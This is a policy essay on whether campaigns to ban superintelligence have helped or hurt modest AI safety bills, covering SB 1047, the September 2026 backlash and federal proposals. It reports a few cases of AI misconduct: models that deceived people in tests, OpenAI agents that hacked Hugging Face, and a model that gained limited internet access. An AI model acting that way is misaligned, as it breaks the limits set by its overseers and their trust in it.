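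Researchers could match signatories by seniority and subject, then count citations to their papers from before March 2023. Including newer papers would confuse lost standing with lost research time, since people who take up campaigning will probably write fewer papers. Suppose yearly citations to the older papers rose by 60% for people who signed only the extinction statement and by 45% for those who also signed the pause letter. The 15-point difference would be a first estimate of how much asking for a pause hurt their standing. Counting new co-authors, job offers and government appointments as well would improve the estimate, since those involve choosing a person and not just a paper.

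The estimate wouldn't be perfect. Some people never saw one of the letters, and those who signed the more controversial one may have done so because they were secure enough not to care about the consequences.

### Influence or independence

Safety researchers who avoid the subject of a ban hope to keep their influence, including their access to AI companies' models and staff. Shlegeris adds that contact with the companies improves their judgment. Critics answer that these researchers give up their independence in return. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, accuses effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much AI safety work, of growing too close to AI companies. The worry seems reasonable, since even Hinton, one of the most eminent people in the field, felt he had to leave Google before he could speak freely.

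Both sides are discussing whether an audience will believe what a researcher reports, and a simple calculation shows how each kind of suspicion weakens a report's influence. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, then hears from an evaluator who has tested it. How much her report should change the minister's estimate depends on how often the minister thinks she would call a dangerous model dangerous, and how often she would call a safe one dangerous. The figures in this example are invented.

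| How the minister sees the evaluator | Calls a dangerous model dangerous | Calls a safe model dangerous | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after an all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |
| Campaigning for a ban | 98% | 40% | 38% | 1% |
| Too close to the company | 50% | 2% | 86% | 11% |

A minister expects someone campaigning for an AI ban to give a warning whatever she finds, so her warnings are much less persuasive. Warnings from someone friendly with an AI company are alarming because they are unexpected, but her reassurances aren't very convincing. Both problems weaken modest measures such as audits, which are only useful if people believe the auditor whatever the result.

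There are good reasons for different people to test models and campaign for a ban. People who test models for companies and governments have good reason not to campaign, and equally good reason not to take the companies' money or hope to work for them next. Tenured professors and retired researchers need less from the companies, so they can be blunt with less risk. But if everyone with access to the strongest models stays quiet about a ban, most of the people asking for one will never have seen those models, which will make them easy for companies to dismiss.

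## How opponents use ban advocacy against modest regulation

Opponents can attack a modest AI bill by associating it with people who want far more drastic measures. Critics did this to California's SB 1047 in 2024, and Trump's allies did it to much of the AI safety movement in September 2026. Both seem to have focused mainly on the movement's donors and its warnings about extinction, and much less on demands for a pause or a ban. Ban campaigns probably make such attacks more convincing but don't appear to be the main reason for them.

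### From an extreme demand to a modest bill

The opponent starts by finding the most extreme demand or statement from anyone connected with AI safety. The opponent then links it to the bill through, for example, a shared donor, a former colleague or a phrase that both sides of the movement use, and argues against the extreme demand, which is much easier than arguing against incident reporting. The conclusion can be wrong even if every fact is correct. For example, audits are not a ban just because the same foundation funds a study of audits and a ban campaign.

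The best example is *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, which Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, published while the bill was close to passing. Ball noted that the Center for AI Safety had co-sponsored the bill and had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, which Ball called effective altruism's "money arm". The article then listed proposals from the Center and others worried about AI. The Center had suggested strict rules for models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. Gladstone AI, a company, had suggested making it a felony to release fairly small open models, which anyone can download and modify. Conjecture, then Connor Leahy's company, had proposed creating an international consortium and outlawing all AI development outside it.

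SB 1047 included none of these. Its threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP, a thousand times the Center's figure, and neither Gladstone nor Conjecture sponsored it. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, lists three sponsors on a California State Senate page: the Center's lobbying arm, Encode (then called Encode Justice) and Economic Security California. Ball doesn't mention the last two, though they complicate the story. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, a sympathetic account based on anonymous supporters of the bill, describes Economic Security California as an ordinary progressive non-profit that mainly wanted a public computing cluster for academics.

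From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* complained that "Doomer billionaires" who believed in human extinction were paying the salaries of a co-sponsor of SB-1047. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, replied "EA just doing EA things" when shown a list of the bill's supporters with ties to effective altruism. Labels like "EA" and "doomer" make the bill easier to oppose, because a listener who already dislikes the group may not ask what is in it.

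### What opponents said about SB 1047

Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047* describes the final bill as doing "remarkably little" considering how fiercely people fought over it. It would have required developers who spent more than $100 million training a model to give the state a safety plan and protect whistleblowers. The version Goldman describes also required them to report safety incidents, pass annual audits and test for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build weapons of mass destruction. They could not have released a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm". Wiener said the state could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed.

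Neither Ball nor From the New World mentions the Future of Life Institute's pause letter or any call for a pause. Nor does Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's case against the bill. Yet opponents had plenty of material for connecting the bill with a pause. Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) pointed out that Elon Musk, who supported the bill, had earlier called for a six-month pause, and it quoted praise for the bill from the Future of Life Institute.

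They attacked the fear of catastrophe instead. Midha, a partner at the firm, called the safety concerns behind the bill "largely science fiction". Yann LeCun blamed "a handful of delusional think tanks" for spreading an illusion of existential risk, according to The Stack's *California pushes forward with AI regulations targeting Big Tech*. A lawyer for the Center's lobbying arm told KQED that people could support the bill without finding such scenarios plausible, because AI might also help hackers take down critical infrastructure. The reply was sensible, but it shows how much effort the sponsors had to put into defending beliefs that the bill didn't require anyone to share.

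Some critics of ban advocacy admire frank warnings about extinction and object only to drastic demands. California is a difficult case for them, because opponents of regulation there could make most of their argument from the warnings alone.

Many opponents also objected to the bill's text. Midha argued that computing would get cheaper and algorithms more efficient, so a fixed threshold would soon cover small developers. He also argued that holding developers responsible for other people's misuse was like blaming a carmaker for an accident in a car that its owner had modified. Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li argued in a Fortune op-ed, quoted by CalChamber (2024), that the bill would penalise developers, stifle open models and hamper academic research. A researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, agreed with the bill's aim of making developers more accountable but thought it overlooked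 models built by public bodies and groups of researchers. OpenAI argued that national security was a matter for the federal government, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

A simple way to separate these objections from guilt by association is to imagine the same bill with different sponsors.

| Objection | Would it still apply with different sponsors? |
|---|---|
| Developers would be liable for what others do with their models | Yes |
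| A fixed threshold would soon be out of date | Yes |
| The shutdown rule would make open models impossible | Yes, if the bill meant what opponents thought |
| A person who helped with the bill could profit from it | Only if the new sponsors had a similar interest |
| Effective altruists pay a sponsor's staff | No |
| Other groups want to outlaw most AI development | No |

Even the objections to the bill's text were sometimes unfair. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists several provisions that opponents misdescribed, including those on perjury, shutdown and which developers the bill covered. Y Combinator had called the shutdown requirement a "de facto ban on open-source AI development", according to GZERO Media. Opponents could therefore call the bill a ban without quoting anyone who advocated one.

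The sponsors had hoped that a modest bill would protect them from attack. Encode's Sunny Gandhi told Goldman that the group tried to stick to "super-reasonable issues" and had not expected such a massive counter-offensive. But months of hostile publicity don't seem to have turned voters against the bill. In a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on, Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%, according to Astral Codex Ten. The legislature passed it by comfortable margins.

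### The governor's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and that it set strict standards for even the most basic functions of a large system.

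Newsom's veto message doesn't mention effective altruism, extinction, a pause or the sponsors' other views. In it, he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. If the message was sincere, the attempt to discredit the sponsors did not affect his decision to veto the bill.

Astral Codex Ten doubts that Newsom's stated reason was sincere. Opponents had complained that the bill might burden small developers, and hardly anyone had asked for it to cover small models too. The account suspects that Newsom listened to rich allies, including Tan and the investor Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to help him survive a 2021 recall election. This is speculation from the losing side, though the stated reason is odd for a governor who then offered no stricter bill. If the account is right, personal access mattered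 more than labels. Tan may also have repeated the remark about effective altruists to Newsom in private, and it may have persuaded him.

Ball was conciliatory after winning. In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, an article in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball worried that the bill's supporters would respond by allying with unions and other critics of technology in a much broader campaign. Ball called the safety movement a long-term friend of technological progress and suggested splitting the bill into smaller parts, such as audits, transparency and whistleblower protections. So Ball had used the association tactic very effectively, but could still tell a modest measure from an extreme one and was willing to discuss the modest one once the threat had passed.

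### The backlash of September 2026

Two years later the same labels reached the White House. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a series of posts that received 173 million views. Dario Amodei then published an essay calling on the industry to "pace the frontier". *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), an analysis for the website Model Republic, examined how opponents responded on Twitter.

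Tyler Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect over 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts that were attacking people who warned about AI. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety is tied to the "woke left", and that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. Another criticised METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. All nine were long-standing, and each spiked immediately after Coxon resigned.

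Many of the busiest accounts, including those of Andreessen Horowitz and the super PAC Leading the Future, had ties to the White House, the AI industry or political groups working for it. Others had no known connection to the industry, and a few were left-wing commentators who thought the companies were exaggerating the danger to sell their products. This makes a single coordinated campaign less likely than a core of groups with a stake in AI policy whose message others repeated for their own reasons.

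Johnston founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that criticises AI companies, and his article openly sympathises with the people under attack, so he is not a neutral observer. His method also has limits unrelated to his views. He looked for accounts that were pushing this story, so it isn't surprising that they pushed it often, and his sample can't show what share of all critics have industry ties. A spike in posts doesn't prove that critics became more hostile. If attacks on effective altruism tripled in a week when all posts about AI tripled, their share of the discussion would not have changed. It seems a bit harsh to count the argument about liability law as an attack, since it is an ordinary policy disagreement.

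The government's part in the backlash is easier to document. On 14 September Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world "a Hoax", according to Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026). *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic and compared it to the investigation into his links with Russia. Trump also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", which dismisses audits as well as a ban.

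A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House shared it. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, as Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. David Sacks described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. The administration was deliberately casting effective altruists as the enemy, according to *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026).

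This is more worrying than the California fight for anyone hoping to keep AI safety out of party politics. The phrase "Americanism, not effective altruism" presents opposition to effective altruism as the position Republicans are supposed to take, while "doomer" suggests only that a person is gloomy and possibly odd.

### Where the critics have a point

In the libertarian magazine Reason, Matthew Petti makes a much more substantial argument than the slogans. Petti thinks fear of superintelligence leads people to support keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few companies or a government. A ban on uncontrolled research, Petti argues, would leave the public knowing less about what AI can do and without the tools to defend itself against harmful uses. Petti's example is *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios by several well-known safety researchers. In the happier one, the US government forces AI companies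 to consolidate under presidential control, and a benevolent AI eventually runs a world government.

The worry about concentrated power is a good argument against a ban that exempts a government project, or against licences that only the largest companies can afford, but a poor one against making companies publish safety plans and report incidents, because those rules would tell the public more. Petti's article also contains some guilt by association, since it treats AI companies and the people who want to stop them as believers in one ideology. A fictional scenario is weak evidence of what anyone wants Congress to pass.

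It is also fair to scrutinise donors, and the connections that opponents describe are often real. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep ties to effective altruism, although Scribner notes that Amodei has not identified as an effective altruist. Johnston accepts that many well-funded groups are trying to reach the public with their message about AI and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. Insiders have made similar criticisms. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes Daniel Filan, a METR researcher, who compared the situation to the three biggest oil companies all having founders deeply worried about climate change.

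The strongest case for scrutiny during the SB 1047 fight concerned Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety. Friedman revealed in *California's Controversial AI Bill* that Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company whose safety tools developers might have bought to comply with the bill. Hendrycks denied that the company planned to offer the required audits, but soon gave up his shares. Astral Codex Ten puts their value at about $20 million and regards the accusation as trolling, which seems too dismissive. Legislators deserve to know when someone who advises on a bill could profit from it, and Hendrycks was more believable after he gave up the shares.

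Legislators should ask opponents the same question. Li's criticisms of the bill influenced several members of Congress, and Nancy Pelosi cited them in her statement against it. According to Astral Codex Ten, neither Pelosi nor Li's article mentioned that Li had founded a billion-dollar AI company backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Either Li's objections or the Center's case for the bill could still have been correct.

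Scrutiny of a group's funding becomes misleading when it replaces an argument about what a bill would do. Funding from Open Philanthropy is a good reason to check a group's research, but it doesn't show whether the group wants a ban. Moderates can probably defend themselves best by publishing their donors and saying clearly which policies they support and which they oppose. Opponents could then no longer present the funding as a discovery, though some would still call them doomers.

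### Guilt by association with violence

The most damaging associations are with violence. Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old outside OpenAI's headquarters and reportedly found a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Transformer reports that the suspect had written about existential risk and posted 34 messages over about two years on PauseAI's public Discord server.

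PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Others in the field also quickly condemned the attack. Some members of the public instead asked on Instagram where they could contribute to the suspect's bail. jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* describes the attack as part of a broader anger at billionaires who seem to be forcing AI on everyone. Two other people were arrested soon afterwards for shooting at the same house, but they reportedly had no connection to the suspect.

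Thirty-four messages on a public server are very weak evidence that PauseAI encouraged an attack, but an opponent can still use them to link the suspect to PauseAI, PauseAI to everyone who warns about extinction, and those people to an audit bill. Johnston describes the September backlash as an attempt to equate support for regulation with extremism, and a firebombing makes the two much easier to equate. Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz has preferred to attack the movement's funding, calling its efforts to warn the public "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money".

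Moderates tend to respond to violent language by cutting ties. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him. According to Transformer, podcast clips had surfaced in which Sherman described burning down AI laboratories as the "proper reaction" to the AI race. He said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the companies down. More broadly, Anton Leicht doubts that the movement should try to become a popular one at all. He worries that a badly run mass movement could destroy both its experts' credibility and the public's mild support for regulation.

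Demands for a ban may not make violence more likely. A person who believes that a company is about to kill everyone might see violence as the lesser evil whether or not anyone is campaigning for a treaty. Warnings of extinction also come from outside the campaign, and Altman himself signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Transformer argues that organised campaigning gives angry people something better to do, and points out that decades of dire climate warnings have not led to the violence against oil executives one might have expected. This argument is plausible but hard to test. Campaigners for a ban still have more reason than anyone to moderate their chat servers and avoid jokes about arson.

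### Would opponents have said it anyway?

Giving up ban advocacy would do little to protect modest bills if opponents would have called every safety advocate a doomer anyway. The best evidence on this comes from attacks on people and bills that never sought a ban.

METR measures AI models' abilities and doesn't campaign to prohibit them, but posts attacking it spiked along with the rest. Johnston thinks Amodei's essay probably drew attention to METR. Amodei runs one of the companies racing to build powerful AI, yet *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that Trump's allies set out to make him the face of "doomerism".

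Transparency laws have drawn similar accusations. In October 2025, weeks after California enacted SB 53, Sacks and OpenAI's Jason Kwon suggested that some safety advocates were serving their own interests or those of billionaires behind the scenes (Zeff, 2025, *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*). Sacks was criticising Anthropic, which had supported SB 53, and Kwon was defending OpenAI's decision to subpoena groups such as Encode, which had co-sponsored it. Both made these accusations before the Future of Life Institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence.

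Opponents have also run comparable campaigns against bills unrelated to superintelligence. Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, found suspiciously similar posts by over a dozen conservative influencers against the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would stop advanced chips from going to China. Johnston also wrote the September analysis, so this isn't independent confirmation.

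These cases all involved a threat to somebody's business or to Trump's plans for AI. Levine, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that opposition was "always latently there" because of commercial interests and because people dislike being held responsible, and that the movement merely activated it by seeking influence. Hendrycks predicted that venture capitalists would oppose SB 1047 "irrespective of its content". Midha comes close to confirming this, since he wanted "zero liability at the model layer", which would rule out a large class of safety laws no matter who proposed them.

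These attacks can't show what would have happened without ban advocacy, because the 2023 pause letter came before all of them. The letter may have led opponents to see every safety proposal as a step towards stopping AI, even if they no longer mention it. But opponents have applied the labels so readily to evaluators, company executives and transparency laws that the movement couldn't have avoided them just by never asking for a ban.

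Ban advocacy could still make labels like "doomer" more persuasive. In a made-up example, 20 legislators are undecided about an audit bill. A lobbyist might win over two of them by calling the bill's supporters doomers, and four by also pointing to a bill with 20-year prison sentences. The ban campaign would then have lost the moderates two votes, since the label alone would have lost them the other two. People often miss this distinction and blame campaigners for the full effect of the attack.

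Ban advocacy could also help modest regulation, since some conservative critics distinguish the two. Townhall's *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) opposes a ban and recommends regulation and security instead. An essay by Jordan Schachtel, excerpted in Welborn (2026), *Super Intelligence Doomers Want to Control a Monster That Doesn’t Exist*, mocks doomers but accepts that engineers must test and monitor AI, and even restrict it when they aren't confident in their controls. Moderates could quote both writers to hesitant Republicans. Perhaps neither writer would have supported safety rules so openly without a more extreme position to reject.

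Johnston's collection of 10,000 posts could help show how much opponents depend on ban advocacy. Someone could count how many mention a ban, a pause or the groups that demand one, then check whether those posts spread further than posts that mention only effective altruists or doomers. If they did, moderates would have a better reason to ask ban campaigners to keep their distance.

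## What happened to modest bills when bans were proposed

American states kept passing modest AI laws while campaigns for a ban grew, and the later laws required more of developers than the earlier ones. Congress passed no such laws, but it was deadlocked before any of its members proposed banning superintelligence. So ban advocacy probably hasn't done overwhelming harm to modest bills. It is much harder to tell whether it helped them, because the ban bill came within weeks of a serious security breach, a widely read resignation and the AI companies' own calls to slow down.

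### State laws

The first three laws below apply to large developers of frontier models, the most advanced models. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe these laws. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes the newest pair.

| Law | Signed | Main duties |
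|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | September 2025 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| RAISE Act, New York | December 2025 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours, pay up to $1 million for a first violation |
| SB 315, Illinois | July 2026 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California | By mid-September 2026 | The state chooses independent bodies to assess new frontier models by 2028 and registers AI auditors by 2029 |

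These laws passed after the 2023 pause letter, which suggests that the letter didn't make AI safety too embarrassing for legislators to touch. Industry got audits removed from SB 53, but Illinois enacted an audit requirement within a year. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, has since signed three AI safety laws, and the last two bring in outside assessors. But LaCasse notes that neither of those two requires a "kill switch", which SB 1047 would have required.

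The state laws provide little evidence of what happens when a ban is under consideration in the same legislature. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before FLI published its Statement on Superintelligence. Illinois enacted its law two months before Senator Bernie Sanders announced his proposed ban. California's legislators had to finish voting by the end of August, so they approved their two bills just before Sanders's announcement. Congress provides better evidence because its members could choose between drastic and modest bills in 2026.

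### March: a moratorium on data centres

In late March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the building and upgrading of AI data centres. They argued that this would allow time to create strong federal safeguards (Noor, *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*).

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) sets no end date. The moratorium would last until Congress required government approval of AI products before release, prevented AI from displacing workers, shared the industry's wealth with the public, protected household electricity bills, gave local communities a veto over new data centres and guaranteed union jobs. The United States would also stop exporting AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws.

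In principle, the moratorium gives AI companies a reason to accept a safety law, because they can't expand until one passes. But it has so many conditions that a senator who cared only about dangerous models couldn't end it by getting a testing bill passed. The conditions seem more like a progressive programme for the whole economy than a first offer in negotiations over audits.

The bill's findings quote FLI's pause letter and its Statement on Superintelligence. This is the clearest written evidence that ban advocacy has influenced a federal bill, but the bill is itself a drastic proposal.

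Moderate Democrats, whose votes any AI safety bill would need, immediately and publicly dismissed the moratorium as "idiocy." Even so, it is hard to find a modest bill that suffered. Illinois enacted the toughest state law four months later, and Democrats in Congress kept sponsoring safety bills with Republicans. The moratorium was also about buildings, jobs and electricity, so a Democrat could despise it without thinking less of people who worry about superintelligence.

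### September: the ban bill

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and published the details on 23 September. The bill has permanent and temporary parts.

The permanent part would ban developing or deploying superintelligence, which Sanders and Casar define broadly enough to include human-level AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also covers systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. That could make the ban much broader than its name suggests, since AI models have already deceived people in tests.

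The temporary part would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would have to submit their plans before starting work and get the department's approval before releasing anything. This licensing system would be a strict version of what some moderates want.

Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", the loss of their right to do business. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone had built.

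The bill had no Republican sponsor, and Cappelletti writes that it faced "long odds" in a Republican Congress that couldn't agree on much weaker rules. Some allies had reservations too. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said that the sponsors deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Steinhauser took the danger seriously, and had called for an enforceable deal between the United States and China three weeks earlier.

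### The milder bills

The day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines for using AI agents safely. Common Dreams notes that the guidelines would be voluntary. Gottheimer and Lawler can't have written their bill in response to an announcement made that day, though they may have known it was coming.

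Several other modest bills were older. Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) found that members of both parties proposed safety rules in 2025 and that Republican Josh Hawley was especially visible. Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced their testing bill that September, a month before FLI's Statement. The Frontier Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would make large developers publish safety frameworks and would override state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call reports that the override put off some safety advocates and Democrats.

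The bill with the best chance of passing was still a draft, which Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, subject to a challenge in court. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions. These terms are fairly demanding for a bill backed by two senior Republicans.

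On 10 September the senators seemed close to introducing the bipartisan AI safety bill (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). By 29 September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). That same day, Democrat Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass another AI safety bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Cruz blocked it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

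A week later Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework stricter than anything she had supported. Under it, NIST would set mandatory standards, the government and outside groups would test models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. Earlier in the year she had co-sponsored a bill by Republican Todd Young for voluntary testing standards. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) links the change to the sharp rise in safety concerns over recent months.

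On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and evaluators wouldn't need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. Detailed criticism got this concession from a powerful company within days, and no one can yet show that the ban bill has achieved as much.

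Since the November elections, the Democrats' plans for the new Congress have included testing and liability but apparently no ban. Some Democrats also want a select committee on AI that can subpoena companies, an idea that Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries was reportedly open to before the elections.

The table lists the main federal proposals, roughly from mildest to strictest. None had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

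| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | Voluntary guidelines for AI agents | Introduced |
| Young's standards bill | Young (R), Cantwell (D) | Voluntary testing standards | Introduced |
| Frontier Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Published safety frameworks, with a three-year override of state laws | Introduced |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Energy Department programme to test advanced AI | Introduced, and its sponsors are asking for a vote |
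| Anthropic's draft | None announced | Power to block a model if a court accepts that catastrophe is imminent | Under revision |
| Lieu and Moran's bill | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | A kill switch in powerful models, and government power to order shutdowns | Introduced |
| Senate Commerce draft | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Duty to prevent catastrophes, power to block unsafe models, override of state laws | Talks stalled |
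| Cantwell's framework | Cantwell (D) | Mandatory standards, continuous testing and audits | Principles only |
| Data centre moratorium | Sanders (I), Ocasio-Cortez (D) | No new AI data centres until Congress passes wide-ranging AI laws | Introduced |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Permanent ban on superintelligence, pause on advanced AI, then licensing | Introduced |

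Six of the eight milder proposals had sponsors from both parties. If the ban had made Republicans unwilling to be associated with AI safety, some of those sponsors should have withdrawn in September. None appears to have done so. Hawley instead pressed harder for a vote, and *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) found lawmakers working together across party lines more than usual. This is some of the best evidence against the ban having seriously hurt Republican support, but it covers only Republicans who were already committed, not those who might have joined later and quietly decided not to.

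### Why the Senate talks stalled

Negotiators had plenty of problems besides the bill from Sanders and Casar, although the collapse of the talks less than a week after its publication looks bad for ban advocacy. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported on 11 September that negotiators disagreed about how far to go. They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, explain that Anthropic, many Democrats and AI safety groups feared the draft would let the industry police itself. So some of the resistance came from people who wanted a stricter bill.

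The delays also began earlier, and a bill faced enough other obstacles to fail without a ban campaign. *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026) reports that Congress was stuck on a package of AI laws in July, with only 33 shared working days left in the year. Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess to concentrate on child safety. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) observes that the parties were also divided internally. Then Trump called the danger a hoax, and House Speaker Mike Johnson indicated that the House would not act before a six-week recess.

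Ban advocacy could still have made agreement harder by encouraging Democrats to hold out for more, since a duty of care may seem weak to a progressive who has just heard Sanders propose a ban. But Cantwell had her own objections to light rules and to overriding state laws, and had been giving the negotiators feedback for some time.

### Has any legislator cited the ban?

No legislator seems to have said publicly that a proposed ban persuaded them to support or oppose a milder bill. Such a statement would be the most useful evidence.

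Johnson's 15 September rejection of a moratorium comes closest to showing that a drastic demand can damage a modest one, since a politician can reject the moratorium and sound as though he has answered the case for testing. But two days earlier Johnson had told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules, so he had a reason to resist testing whether or not anyone wanted a moratorium.

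There is less evidence that proposing bans helped modest bills. Steinhauser used the ban to present his own group as measured, but he isn't a legislator. On the day Sanders and Casar published their bill, Democrat Ro Khanna called for "basic inspections and safety standards" in an agreement with China. His position was milder, but he didn't present it as an alternative to the ban. In their letter asking for a vote, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that attacks by rogue AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger.

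Potential presidential candidates also released AI plans that month. Newsom signed an order on 18 September to speed up independent oversight in California, and Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, announced a plan four days later. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reports that progressives want candidates to treat the ban as a top priority. Newsom and Moore might have acted partly to avoid looking timid beside Sanders, and might also have been responding to daily news coverage of AI.

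Public silence is weak evidence, because legislators often keep their best arguments for private meetings. A Democrat trying to win over a reluctant Republican could easily say that the alternative to this bill is a proposal like Sanders's, and nobody outside the room would know. Sanders also planned a closed briefing in mid-September for colleagues from both parties, with Geoffrey Hinton and FLI's Max Tegmark as speakers. Some attendees may have left more willing to vote for a modest bill. If so, ban advocates helped by persuading colleagues, and the demand for a ban might have contributed nothing.

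### Other explanations for September

The other events of those months could explain most of what legislators did.

- **July:** OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Anthropic and Meta later admitted to similar incidents.
- **18 August:** OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.
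- **3 September:** Sanders and Casar announced the ban bill. OpenAI released a new model, Astra, the same day.
- **8 September:** Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction.
- **9 September:** OpenAI emailed congressional offices, urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation".
- **Mid-September:** The heads of the leading AI companies called for a slower race.
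- **20 September to 1 October:** OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one gained limited internet access, as it explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).
- **23 September:** Sanders and Casar published the details of their bill. Technology executives were urging the United Nations to act at about the same time, as Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, notes.

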